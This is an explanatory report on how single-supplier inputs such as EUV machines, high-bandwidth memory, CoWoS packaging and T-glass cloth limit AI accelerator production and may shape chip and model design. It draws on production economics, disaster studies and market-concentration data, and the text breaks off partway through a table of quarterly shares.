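# How single-supplier chips and materials constrain the design of AI systems

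## What goes into an AI chip, and what it means for supply to constrain design

An AI accelerator is a package of silicon chips built for the arithmetic used in machine learning. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips are all accelerators, and the companies that develop large AI models run many thousands of them in data centres. Very few companies can make the parts of an accelerator. One Dutch company sells the machines that print the finest circuits, one Taiwanese company makes most of the leading processors, three companies make the memory, and a Japanese textile firm weaves nearly all of the glass cloth that keeps the package flat.

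Each of these is a chokepoint, meaning a production step or input that comes from one to three firms, or from one country, and that buyers cannot quickly replace. Chokepoints can limit how many accelerators the industry builds. They may also influence what engineers design, from the amount of memory on a chip to the structure of the models that run on it, and perhaps how much computing power developers use to make those models safe. The limit on production is fairly easy to document, but the influence on design is much harder to establish, and understanding why requires some knowledge of the parts.

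### From order to data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factory. Its engineers draw, simulate and check the circuits with specialised design software, supplied mainly by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, follows an accelerator through its production and notes that even this software is hard to replace, because engineers have to approve the tools, the circuit libraries and the factory's specifications together. AMD works in much the same way. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres with outside partners. According to *Methodology*, the documentation for a dataset on chip components from the research institute Epoch AI, Google works with Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon works with Marvell and Alchip on Trainium.

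The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Nvidia names both TSMC and Samsung as foundries in the *Business* section of its annual report for fiscal 2026. TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, for the leading accelerators. The foundry prints the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer twelve inches across. For the finest layers it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. It also needs equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers, supplied by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA; blank wafers from Shin-Etsu and SUMCO; and light-sensitive coatings from JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. One finished wafer yields dozens of logic dies.

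Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked vertically so that they can sit right beside the logic die. TSMC then uses a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) to join the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows shorter and denser connections than ordinary packaging. Packaging can't begin until all the HBM has arrived, so a late memory delivery leaves a finished logic die idle, and failed packaging can scrap the die and the memory together. Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

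The package rests on a substrate, a small, stiff circuit board that carries power and signals to the rest of the server. Ibiden and Shinko Electric make substrates in Japan, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek make them in South Korea. The substrates' insulating film comes from Ajinomoto, a food company. *The ABF substrate data center roadmap* (Uko, 2026) describes film-based substrates as a separate supply bottleneck. The stiffness comes from T-glass, a glass cloth that barely expands when heated. Nittobo weaves the cloth, firms such as Mitsubishi Gas Chemical and Doosan press it into laminate, and the substrate makers build on the laminate. If the board bends during the hot stages of production, fine circuits can break, as ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다* explains. Bigger packages make bending worse, and TrendForce reports that manufacturers are doubling the T-glass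 in the core of the substrate and adding layers.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Quanta mount the finished packages on boards and build the servers. A cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google installs the servers and links them with switches and optical cables from Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista and others. Any of this equipment can also arrive late, leaving the accelerators idle in the data center.

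An accelerator needs every part, so total output at a given time is limited by whichever part is in shortest supply, called the binding input. The binding input changes over time, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and memory after that. It is not necessarily the input with the fewest suppliers. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, yet TSMC's finance chief, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), foresaw no bottleneck in the company's expansion plans, because it books its tools with suppliers well in advance.

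### Why so few firms supply these steps, and why capacity takes years

Catching up with TSMC takes years as well as a great deal of money. TSMC set its capital budget for 2026 alone at 60 to 64 billion dollars. When an analyst asked whether Samsung, with its large memory profits, or Intel, with government support, might catch up, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei answered that money does not buy a shortcut. He estimated that a customer needs about five years to learn a foundry's technology, run test chips, correct the design and prepare production jointly with the foundry. Wei has an obvious interest in telling customers that leaving is difficult, but factories also take years. SemiWiki quotes him as saying that building one takes two to three years and bringing it up to full output takes another one to two.

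Materials makers also build up this kind of know-how. Nittobo started as a cotton and silk spinner in 1923, and its recipes combine particular glasses and weaving methods. Only a few firms kept investing in the most advanced methods, because the business traditionally earned little, according to tportal's *Bez ovoga ne mogu ni Apple ni Nvidia*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

Buyers also have to qualify a new supplier, material or part, which means testing it before they approve it. A supplier that passes becomes a second source. Qualifying T-glass, for example, is slow because the cloth lies deep inside the substrate and nobody can repair it after assembly. MacRumors' *Apple Struggling With Key Material Shortage as AI Chips Drain Supply* (2026), summarizing reporting by Nikkei Asia, describes Apple's attempt to qualify smaller Chinese weavers, including Grace Fabric Technology.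 Progress was slow even though Apple asked Mitsubishi Gas Chemical to oversee quality improvements. Apple also discussed using a lower grade of cloth as a stopgap, but that would also have needed extensive testing and would have done little for products due in 2026.

So whether a material is a chokepoint depends partly on which suppliers the buyers will accept, as well as on how many suppliers there are. ZDNet Korea reports a forecast by the research firm Prismark that the shortage of Nittobo's cloth will keep growing, while rivals' expansion could ease the shortage across the market. Which shortage matters depends on whether Nvidia, Google and Amazon will accept the rivals' cloth. A source in the Korean circuit-board industry told the outlet that the gap in quality remains wide, so the buyers' caution may well be justified.

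Suppliers have their own reasons to expand cautiously. Wei told analysts that he believes every customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since each customer plans to win. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres before it commits money. Nittobo does not expect AI demand to keep growing at its present rate, and it would still own any factory it built for a boom after the boom ended. *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's latest plan would raise capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level, but only by fiscal 2029.

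Supply is somewhat flexible in the meantime. TSMC converts equipment from an older process to a newer one, and AI firms can outbid phone makers for wafers. Buyers also reserve capacity. Nvidia says it may do so by placing orders it cannot cancel, paying premiums and providing deposits. It has also directly approached Nittobo, a supplier several steps up the chain, which a Tom's Hardware interviewee called unprecedented.

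### What models ask of the hardware

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters. To train the model, the developer repeatedly runs text through it, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters, using thousands of accelerators. Inference means using the trained model to produce answers. Models handle text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and normally generate an answer one token at a time.

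Besides fast arithmetic, the accelerator needs memory capacity, which is the amount of data its HBM can hold. A model with 200 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 200 gigabytes. That fits on one Nvidia B300 accelerator, which has 288 gigabytes, but not on an older H200, which has 141. Two H200s could hold the model together, but they would have to exchange intermediate results for every token. The speed of that exchange is the interconnect bandwidth.

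Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the logic die can read its own memory. To generate a token, the accelerator has to read every parameter that the token uses. At an illustrative 4,000 gigabytes a second, it can read 200 gigabytes of parameters at most twenty times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators partly get around this limit by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters helps generate many answers.

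Two features of model design affect how these limits apply. The KV cache holds results for earlier tokens, which the model rereads for each new token. It grows with the length of the conversation and takes up memory that the parameters also need. In a mixture of experts, each token uses only some of the parameters, which reduces arithmetic and reading, but the full set must still be held in memory. Governments can also limit hardware. US export rules for China cover both memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth.

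### Four effects of scarcity, and one on safety

Suppose memory makers can deliver eight million HBM stacks in a year and every accelerator uses eight (the numbers are invented). The industry can then build one million accelerators that year. If buyers want more, the shortage limits how many systems get built, and if buyers bid against one another, it also raises the price. Neither effect by itself changes how the systems are designed.

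Now suppose that a chip designer puts six stacks on each package. The same memory supply then goes into about 1.33 million accelerators, each with a quarter less memory. This changes the chip specification, and it may also change model architecture, since developers working with less memory per chip may use a smaller KV cache or divide the model differently across chips. The effects of scarcity also offset one another. In this example the redesign yields a third more accelerators, so counting only the missing accelerators would make the scarcity look mild because the design had changed to reduce that number.

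Prices can also understate a shortage, because when a supplier holds them down, customers have to queue for supply. Wei said that TSMC does not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it, and that the company works with customers to allocate wafers among types of chip. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) lists the effects such a shortage may have on cloud customers: fewer accelerators to rent, longer waits for reserved capacity and less predictable prices.

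Chip shortages can affect safety because safety measures need accelerators too. A developer uses them to have a second model screen the first one's answers, or to test a model at length before release. The safety overhead is this extra computation as a percentage of the work it protects. With an overhead of 10 percent, a fully occupied fleet can serve about 9 percent less ordinary work. The developer can buy more accelerators to make up for this when they are plentiful. In a shortage, the overhead reduces the computing power available to customers, so developers may be tempted to trim it, though they could just as well protect it and turn customers away. For universities, Marciniak argues that dependence on companies' models and cloud credits can pull research away from independent replication and safety testing, but he does not measure how often that happens.

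### How one could tell

The size of each effect is hard to estimate because engineers economise even when supply is ample. Putting less memory on a chip can make a cheaper product for a different customer, and a mixture of experts saves money even for a developer with plenty of accelerators. Attributing a design to scarcity therefore requires some idea of what the same people would have built without it. It helps to check whether the design changed after the shortage began and to compare it with the work of developers who had ample supply. The strongest evidence would be a design that reverts when supply recovers, though developers may keep a change made under scarcity if it proves to be an improvement.

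Economic theory can describe the conditions under which a buyer redesigns a product instead of paying more, but not how large the effects are. Market and component data are better for identifying which input limits production, but they are estimates. Epoch AI infers the number of chips from company revenue and assumed prices, then uses assumed die sizes and yields to estimate the components needed. Even an exact count would not show what chip a designer had wanted to make.

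Reports of changed products give more direct evidence of the design decision, but they often rely on unnamed sources and seldom rule out other motives. Developers' engineering papers document what a design saved and sometimes why the team chose it, but teams tend to write up only what worked. Export controls allow a comparison between developers who face a hardware limit and those who do not. This comparison is the nearest thing to an experiment here, but it is imperfect because the two groups differ in other ways and the rules kept changing.

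Supply interruptions, such as embargoes and factory fires, have clear dates and causes, but many end before anyone could redesign a chip. Older cases from defence and civil industry last long enough to include redesign, but they are less closely analogous to AI chips. Measurements of safety overhead show how many resources a protection uses, but a separate record of the developer's choices would be needed to show whether scarcity led anyone to drop it. Records of stockpiles, subsidies and second sources help show how long a chokepoint lasts after a government or buyer decides to remove it.

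## Economic theory: when a scarce input changes a design and not only its price

When an input is scarce, buyers may have to pay more for it or may be unable to get as much as they need. These two effects can differ greatly in size. A shortage of a material that accounts for very little of an accelerator's cost may still prevent anyone from making one, and fairly simple production theory explains why.

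### The price channel

Take a manufacturer that can buy as much of every input as it wants at the market price. Let C be the cost of making one unit of its product, p the price of one input, and x the amount of that input in each unit. The input's cost share is then θ = px/C. If p rises by 1 percent and the manufacturer keeps its recipe, the bill for that input also rises by 1 percent, and the total cost rises by θ times 1 percent. Changing the recipe would save a little, but for a small price rise the saving is negligible, because the manufacturer had already chosen the cheapest recipe at the old price. In symbols:

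$$\frac{d \ln C}{d \ln p} = \theta$$

Suppose that a product costs 1,000 dollars to make and contains one dollar's worth of special glass, a cost share of 0.1 percent. If the price of the glass rises tenfold, the glass costs ten dollars and the product costs 1,009, or 0.9 percent more. The price rise can't add more than that, since a manufacturer that finds a way to use less glass pays less. A redesign could save at most nine dollars a unit, and that saving would have to cover the engineering and testing. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this calculation to AI's supply chain and concludes that the risk to buyers from a chokepoint such as gallium refining is losing the input rather than paying more for it.

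### The quantity channel

The calculation changes if the supply of glass halves and suppliers cannot provide more at any price. One manufacturer can still outbid another, but together they have only half the glass to use. How much output they lose depends on how well other inputs can replace it.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which buyers reduce their use of an input, relative to other inputs, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. If the relative price of glass doubles, buyers with an elasticity of 0.5 use about 30 percent less glass for a given amount of everything else. With an elasticity of 0.1 they use about 7 percent less, and with an elasticity of zero they use inputs in the same proportions at any price.

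A constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ is the same for every combination of inputs. Let s be the scarce input's cost share before the shortage and a the fraction of its supply that remains, while the supply of all other inputs stays the same. Output Y, relative to its earlier level Y₀, is then:

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[\, s\,a^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-s) \,\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

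*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) derives a formula of this form for a whole economy in which all inputs are equally hard to replace.

If the cost share is 1 percent and the supply halves, then s = 0.01 and a = 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent inside the bracket is −1. The bracket comes to 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 = 1.01, and output is 1/1.01 of its former level, a loss of about 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.1, the exponent is −9. Since 0.5 to the power −9 is 512, the bracket comes to 5.12 + 0.99 = 6.11. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.82, a loss of 18 percent. At elasticities of one and zero, the formula has to be taken as a limit, which is 0.5 to the power 0.01 at one and 0.5 at zero.

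| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost when an input with a 1% cost share is halved | Output then gained from 1% more of that input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.84% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |

An input's share of total cost is a reasonable guide to how much output is lost when its supply is cut, as long as the elasticity of substitution is about 0.5 or higher. Below 0.2, the loss rises steeply as the elasticity falls. At zero, the cost share has no effect, and halving the supply of an indispensable part halves output whether the part costs a cent or half the price of the product.

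### What one more unit is worth

The last column of the table is about the scarce input's shadow price, which is the economic term for the value of one additional unit. The shadow price can be far above the invoice price, particularly when a supplier holds prices down and allocates its output among customers, as TSMC says it does.

The earlier example of eight million HBM stacks can show how this affects a design. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a manufacturer puts eight stacks in each accelerator and pays $500 for each stack. The other parts cost $10,000 per accelerator, and the accelerator sells for $30,000. One more stack would let the manufacturer build another eighth of an accelerator, which would bring in $3,750 and require $1,250 of other parts. The stack is therefore worth $2,500 to the manufacturer, five times its price.

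A memory shortage can make it worthwhile for the manufacturer to switch to a version with six stacks. If it could buy any amount of memory at 500 dollars a stack, dropping two stacks would save 1,000 dollars, and the six-stack version would be the better product only if customers paid more than 29,000 dollars for it. In the shortage, the two stacks are worth 5,000 dollars because they can go into other accelerators, so the six-stack version is the better product at any price above 25,000 dollars. If customers would pay 27,000 dollars for it, the manufacturer should make the six-stack version during the shortage and the eight-stack version when memory is plentiful.

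The six-stack plan uses a third more logic dies and substrates for the same amount of memory. This would look wasteful if memory were plentiful, but here only memory is scarce. For the same reason, it would be worth the manufacturer spending up to 2,500 dollars on extra circuitry or software to save one stack, as long as the accelerator remained just as useful.

The answer changes if packaging is the limiting input. Suppose the manufacturer can package only one million accelerators a year, whatever their size, but can buy all the memory it wants. The eight-stack version earns a profit of 16,000 dollars per package and the six-stack version 14,000, so the manufacturer should keep the extra memory. A designer therefore has to guess which input will be scarce when the chip reaches production, which may not be the one that is scarce during design.

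### Why substitution becomes easier

In the first weeks of a shortage, the elasticity for a finished design is close to zero. The manufacturer can use up its stock or move memory from one product to another, but it cannot build an accelerator designed for eight memory stacks with fewer. Over the following months it may qualify another supplier, and eventually it can redesign the product. Each step gives buyers more ways to replace the missing input, so the elasticity rises. If the elasticity rose from zero to 0.1 and then to 0.5 while supply stayed at half its normal level, the loss in the table would shrink from 50 percent to 18 percent and then to 1 percent.

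Baqaee and Farhi also find that output losses depend heavily on how easily resources can move. They simulate an American economy of 88 industries under two extreme assumptions. In one, workers cannot leave their industry, which Baqaee and Farhi consider more realistic in the short run. In the other, workers move freely, as they might over several years. For disturbances of the size that accumulates over four years, the uneven way in which industries depend on one another lowers average output by 1.3 percent when workers cannot move and by about half a percent when they can. The simulation keeps the elasticities fixed, so it leaves out the further gain from redesigning products.

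Replacing a supplier is also different from replacing its product. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms in the same industry tend to be substitutes, while the products of different industries tend to be complements, which buyers need together. If one of many bakeries closes, its customers can go to another. But if a firm such as ASML, which is the only one in its industry, stopped producing, its customers would have to go without the product at least until another firm learned to make it. Qualifying a second source matters so much because it lets buyers get the same product elsewhere if they lose the first supplier.

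### Hulten's theorem and the oil shocks

If small inputs can do so much damage, why would an economist ever judge an industry's importance by its sales? One reason is a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It applies to an efficient economy, in which competition already directs every resource to its most valuable use. If the productivity of one producer changes slightly, total output changes by that percentage multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP:

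$$\frac{d \ln Y}{d \ln A_i} = \lambda_i$$

Here A_i is the productivity of producer i, and λ_i is its sales divided by GDP. If productivity falls 1 percent in an industry with sales worth 4 percent of GDP, total output falls 0.04 percent. As with the price channel, resources were already in their best uses, so moving them after a small disturbance gains almost nothing. Only the direct effect remains, regardless of how hard the industry's product is to replace.

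Baqaee and Farhi accept Hulten's theorem but point out that it is exact only for very small changes. They compare Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so the theorem implies that a given small setback would do equal harm in either. But losing a large share of the electricity supply would surely be worse than losing the same share of Walmart, because shoppers can go to other stores, while factories and offices have little to use in place of electricity.

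Baqaee and Farhi account for the difference by adding a second term, which depends on the elasticities, to the calculation. When inputs are hard to replace, this term makes the predicted losses larger and the predicted gains smaller than in Hulten's theorem. For the input in the table with an elasticity of 0.1, the theorem predicts a loss of 0.7 percent from halving the supply. The second term raises the prediction to 2.8 percent, but the full formula gives 18 percent, so the correction is much too small for a cut this large.

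They also apply their method to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979, and they estimate that oil production fell about 13 percent below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Multiplying 13 percent by the 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output, while using the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, gives 0.61 percent. The 13 percent figure is debatable, as they acknowledge, but the ratio between the two results does not depend on it.

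The oil example suggests a test for whether buyers find an input hard to replace. If they do, the input's share of total spending rises when its supply falls, because the price rises proportionally more than the quantity falls. The test works only if the price is free to rise. The theory is also weaker when applied to chips, because both Hulten's theorem and the reply to it assume competitive producers that take prices as given, and the sole seller of EUV machines does not. Baqaee and Farhi say that in inefficient economies, the effects they add can matter even for small disturbances.

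### Natural disasters as a test

Testing the theory requires shortages that the buyers did not cause. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) uses shortages that followed 41 American hurricanes, floods, blizzards and other disasters between 1978 and 2013. Each disaster did more than a billion dollars' worth of damage and lasted less than 30 days. Listed companies in the United States have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could work out who supplied whom. In a sample of 2,051 customer firms, they compared the sales growth of firms after a disaster struck the county of a supplier's headquarters with that of firms whose suppliers had escaped. They left out supplier-customer pairs headquartered within 300 miles of each other, to avoid mistaking direct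 storm damage for the effect of a missing part.

The suppliers' sales growth fell by about 3 to 4.5 percentage points for three quarters. Their customers' growth fell by 2 to 3 points, with the largest effect about a year after the disaster. These suppliers accounted for only around 2.5 percent of their customers' cost of goods sold. If customers had lost sales in proportion to that share, a 4 percent drop in a supplier's sales would have reduced theirs by about 0.1 percent. The authors think the share understates the suppliers' importance, because the cost of goods sold includes wages, but that can hardly explain why the actual drop was at least twenty times larger.

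In theory, the damage should be greatest when the supplier is hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat tried to identify such suppliers by whether their industry sells differentiated goods, how much they spend on research, and how many patents they hold. When a disaster struck a supplier of differentiated goods, customers' sales growth fell by 5.0 percentage points, against 0.2 for other suppliers. The falls were 3.9 and 1.8 points for suppliers with high and low research spending, and 3.9 and 2.0 for those with many and few patents. The disasters had not hurt the specialised suppliers more than the others, so their customers probably suffered more because those suppliers were harder to replace.

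The disaster also hurt firms whose only connection to it was a customer they shared with a supplier it hit, reducing their sales growth by 3.8 percentage points. If their products had been good substitutes for the missing ones, the customer would have bought more from them. It evidently bought less, much as an accelerator maker that is short of memory needs fewer logic dies. The estimated losses were slightly larger than a model of a production network predicts, even for elasticities near zero.

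For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40. The customers did not make up those sales later, as their sales growth never rose above normal in the following quarters. Their shares lost about 1 percent of their value.

This is good evidence that specificity matters more than cost share during a short interruption. It is weaker evidence about chokepoints that last for years, because most of these disruptions faded within a few quarters. The study covers only suppliers with a major customer, and it measures sales rather than the contents of products. In a VoxEU summary, the authors suggest that the result probably extends to strikes and to parts a firm makes itself, but they did not test either.

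### Telling a redesign from a delay

The customer firms in Barrot and Sauvagnat's study lost sales but, as far as anyone knows, did not change their products. So a fall in output, even a permanent one, does not show that a shortage has constrained design.

The clearest sign that a shortage has changed a design is a change in the amount of the scarce input in each product. If a memory shortage only delays accelerators, each one shipped contains as much memory as before, and shipments fall in proportion to the memory supply. Once the memory arrives, sales should rise above normal for a while as manufacturers fill the delayed orders. If designers respond to the shortage, memory per accelerator falls, and shipments fall by a smaller percentage than the memory supply. Designers should also use more of the plentiful inputs to compensate.

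The theory predicts that designers will save the input with the high shadow price, which may not be the one whose price rose most. When the binding input changes, the direction of the redesign should change too. Epoch AI estimates that the shortage moved from packaging to memory during 2025, which offers a way to test the theory. Chips designed for a memory shortage should carry less memory in each package than chips designed for a packaging shortage.

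A new chip takes years to design, so a lower specification that appears within weeks of a shortage is more likely to be an existing variant that the manufacturer has chosen to sell. Contracts complicate the comparison between buyers, because a firm whose fixed allocation of memory is smaller than its needs has a reason to economise even if it pays the old price, while a firm that has reserved all it could use does not.

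### The missing elasticities

All these predictions depend on the elasticities, and reliable estimates are rare. Baqaee and Farhi use three for the entire American economy because they found no estimates for individual industries. They set the elasticity at 0.9 between the goods that consumers buy, 0.5 between labour and purchased inputs, and 0.001 between different purchased inputs.

A dispute over Russian gas shows how much can depend on such choices. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a group of economists estimated what Germany would lose if Russian energy imports stopped. According to the *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022), the loss depends mainly on the importance of the imported fuel in production and the elasticity of substitution between that fuel and other inputs. The published version, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the effects would be "substantial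 but manageable" because firms could replace some of the energy. In *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo*, Geerolf (2023) argues that the original estimate of 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP was strongly biased towards a small loss, as was a later estimate of 0.3 percent for France's Council of Economic Analysis.

Energy economists had decades of data on how firms respond to fuel prices, but none of these studies estimates an elasticity for HBM, T-glass or advanced packaging. An elasticity for a chip already in production will also be a poor guide to the next generation. The only way to learn how replaceable these inputs are is to look at what chip makers and model developers did when they could not get enough of them.

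## Market shares and component counts: which inputs are concentrated and which ran short

Memory and packaging shortages push chip designers in different directions, so it helps to know which input was short, and when, before asking how designers responded. Akimitsu, cited earlier on cost shares, measures how few suppliers each input has, while Epoch AI estimates how much of the supply the largest chip designers used. The two sets of figures point to different parts of the supply chain.

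### How few suppliers each input has

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in percent:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so ten firms with 10 percent each give 1,000 and a monopolist gives 10,000. American antitrust agencies regard a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. For HBM, Akimitsu puts the leader's share at about 57 percent, with two other firms holding the rest. If they hold 22 and 21 percent, the index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, the figure Akimitsu reports. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, here 2.4.

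Akimitsu's preprint puts the layers of the AI industry on this scale, with figures as of July 2026:

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| HBM | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
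| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The concentration index is lowest for the models people use and rises towards the machines and materials at the start of the supply chain. Competition authorities have mostly studied the models.

For minerals, Akimitsu also compares three stages. One is reserves, the ore that miners could extract profitably at current prices. The reserves index measures how evenly that ore is distributed among countries.

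| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

Refining is the most concentrated stage in every row. China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the cobalt. Akimitsu infers that most of this concentration comes from where companies and governments built refineries, with geology playing little part. Gallium also supports this inference, because nobody mines it. Refineries recover it as a by-product of alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. According to an assessment Akimitsu cites, existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times as much gallium as is now produced.

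There is less data on the minerals used in chips than on those used across the industry. Akimitsu classes all four minerals in the table as inputs to power equipment and data centres. Of the three classed as inputs to chips, gallium and silicon have no reserve figures and tungsten has no refining figure, so these figures don't allow a comparison of all three stages for any of them. Even where ore is plentiful, chip makers can't use it until someone builds a refinery to process it.

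### Firms, countries and proxies on one scale

The gallium figure treats China as a single supplier, while the HBM figure treats Samsung and SK Hynix as two. In Akimitsu's data, this choice makes a large difference. Counted by company, the production of frontier models had an index of about 490 in 2025. Counted by country, it had reached about 5,500 by July 2026, since almost all the developers are American or Chinese. Counted that way, AI models would rank above HBM in the first table. But if HBM makers were also counted by country, the two South Korean firms would become one supplier and the HBM index would rise to roughly 6,600.

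Part of the steep rise in concentration towards raw materials therefore comes from switching from firms' shares to countries' shares. Country shares are appropriate for assessing the risk of an embargo, because a government can stop exports from all its companies at once. They are less useful for assessing a shortage of factory capacity, because a second firm in the same country may be able to fill the order.

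The figure for model usage has a different weakness. It counts only requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. It leaves out people who use a model company's own app or buy access from that company directly. OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch between models, so its usage is probably more evenly divided than the wider market. Akimitsu labels the figure a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot from one platform. The cloud index is also a proxy, which uses revenue because figures for installed computing power were not available.

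Akimitsu assigns EUV the maximum value without measuring it, because ASML has no competitors.

The index for packaging depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu treats each production step as a separate market because buyers cannot find a substitute for it. But CoWoS is TSMC's own process, and TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes CoWoS orders spilling over to the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor and to Intel's rival process, EMIB. If chip designers accept these alternatives, the market is wider and its index is lower than 8,100.

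The data for the middle of the chain are also incomplete. For blank silicon wafers, Akimitsu reports only that five firms hold 90 percent of the market. If their shares were equal, the concentration index would be about 1,620, lower than for HBM, although wafers come earlier in production. So concentration may not rise with every step back along the chain, even if the two ends do differ.

### Why a large share does not prove a shortage

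The HHI is calculated from market shares alone. If demand for packaging doubled overnight and TSMC could not expand, its customers would face a severe shortage, but TSMC would still have 90 percent of production and the index would still be 8,100. If TSMC then built enough capacity for everyone, the index would stay the same.

An input can also run short without a dominant supplier. Akimitsu gives no index for electricity because no company or country controls it, yet a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008. Conversely, ASML is a sole supplier, but TSMC does not expect its machines to become a bottleneck. Akimitsu also accepts that a supplier with a high market share may be unable to raise prices, for instance where newcomers can enter easily or the buyer is powerful.

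High concentration leaves buyers with few alternatives if a supplier fails. Identifying a current shortage requires comparing the quantity available with the quantity buyers need.

### From chip sales to wafers, packages and memory

Epoch AI makes a comparison of this kind for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, covering each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It first estimates how many accelerators were sold. Companies publish revenue by business segment, so Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip types and divides each part by an assumed price.

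Epoch AI then works out when the factories used the components. It uses lags of eight weeks for packaging and ten for logic, so it assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory in each quarter's chips, and 77 percent of the logic wafers, to the previous quarter.

Revenue figures exclude chips that a company has made but not sold. Epoch AI estimates these from inventories, which for Nvidia came to $21.4 billion in January 2026. It also adds 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that Nvidia made for China, which used memory and packaging even though Nvidia wrote them off after the United States restricted their sale in April 2025.

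Epoch AI then converts the number of chips into components. Let N be the number of accelerators, d the number of logic dies on a wafer, k the number of packages on a packaging wafer, g the gigabytes of memory in each accelerator and p the price of a gigabyte. The yields y₁ and y₂ are the fractions of dies and of packages that work. For an accelerator with one logic die:

$$\text{logic wafers} = \frac{N}{d\,y_1 y_2}, \qquad \text{packaging wafers} = \frac{N}{k\,y_2}, \qquad \text{memory spending} = \frac{N g p}{y_2}$$

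A million accelerators would need about 25,000 logic wafers, 70,000 packaging wafers and $3.2 billion of memory under invented but plausible specifications. These assume 60 dies per logic wafer, 15 packages per packaging wafer, 200 gigabytes of memory per accelerator at $15 per gigabyte, and yields of 70 percent for dies and 95 percent for packages. The packaging yield affects all three totals because a failed package can destroy the die and memory inside it.

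Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component differently. TSMC publishes its revenue for each process generation. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre (3nm) process, which is newer than the 5nm family used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At an assumed $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI divides this by TSMC's estimated 90 percent share of advanced production to reach a world total of 445,000. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. It measures the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in dollars, using the memory makers' revenue and market shares and Micron's estimates of the market's size, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

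Finally, it divides each designer's consumption by the supply. Because nearly every number is uncertain, it repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

### Packaging ran short first, then memory

On the page that treats 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took over 90 percent of both CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers. The quarterly estimates show the shortage moving from packaging to memory:

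| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
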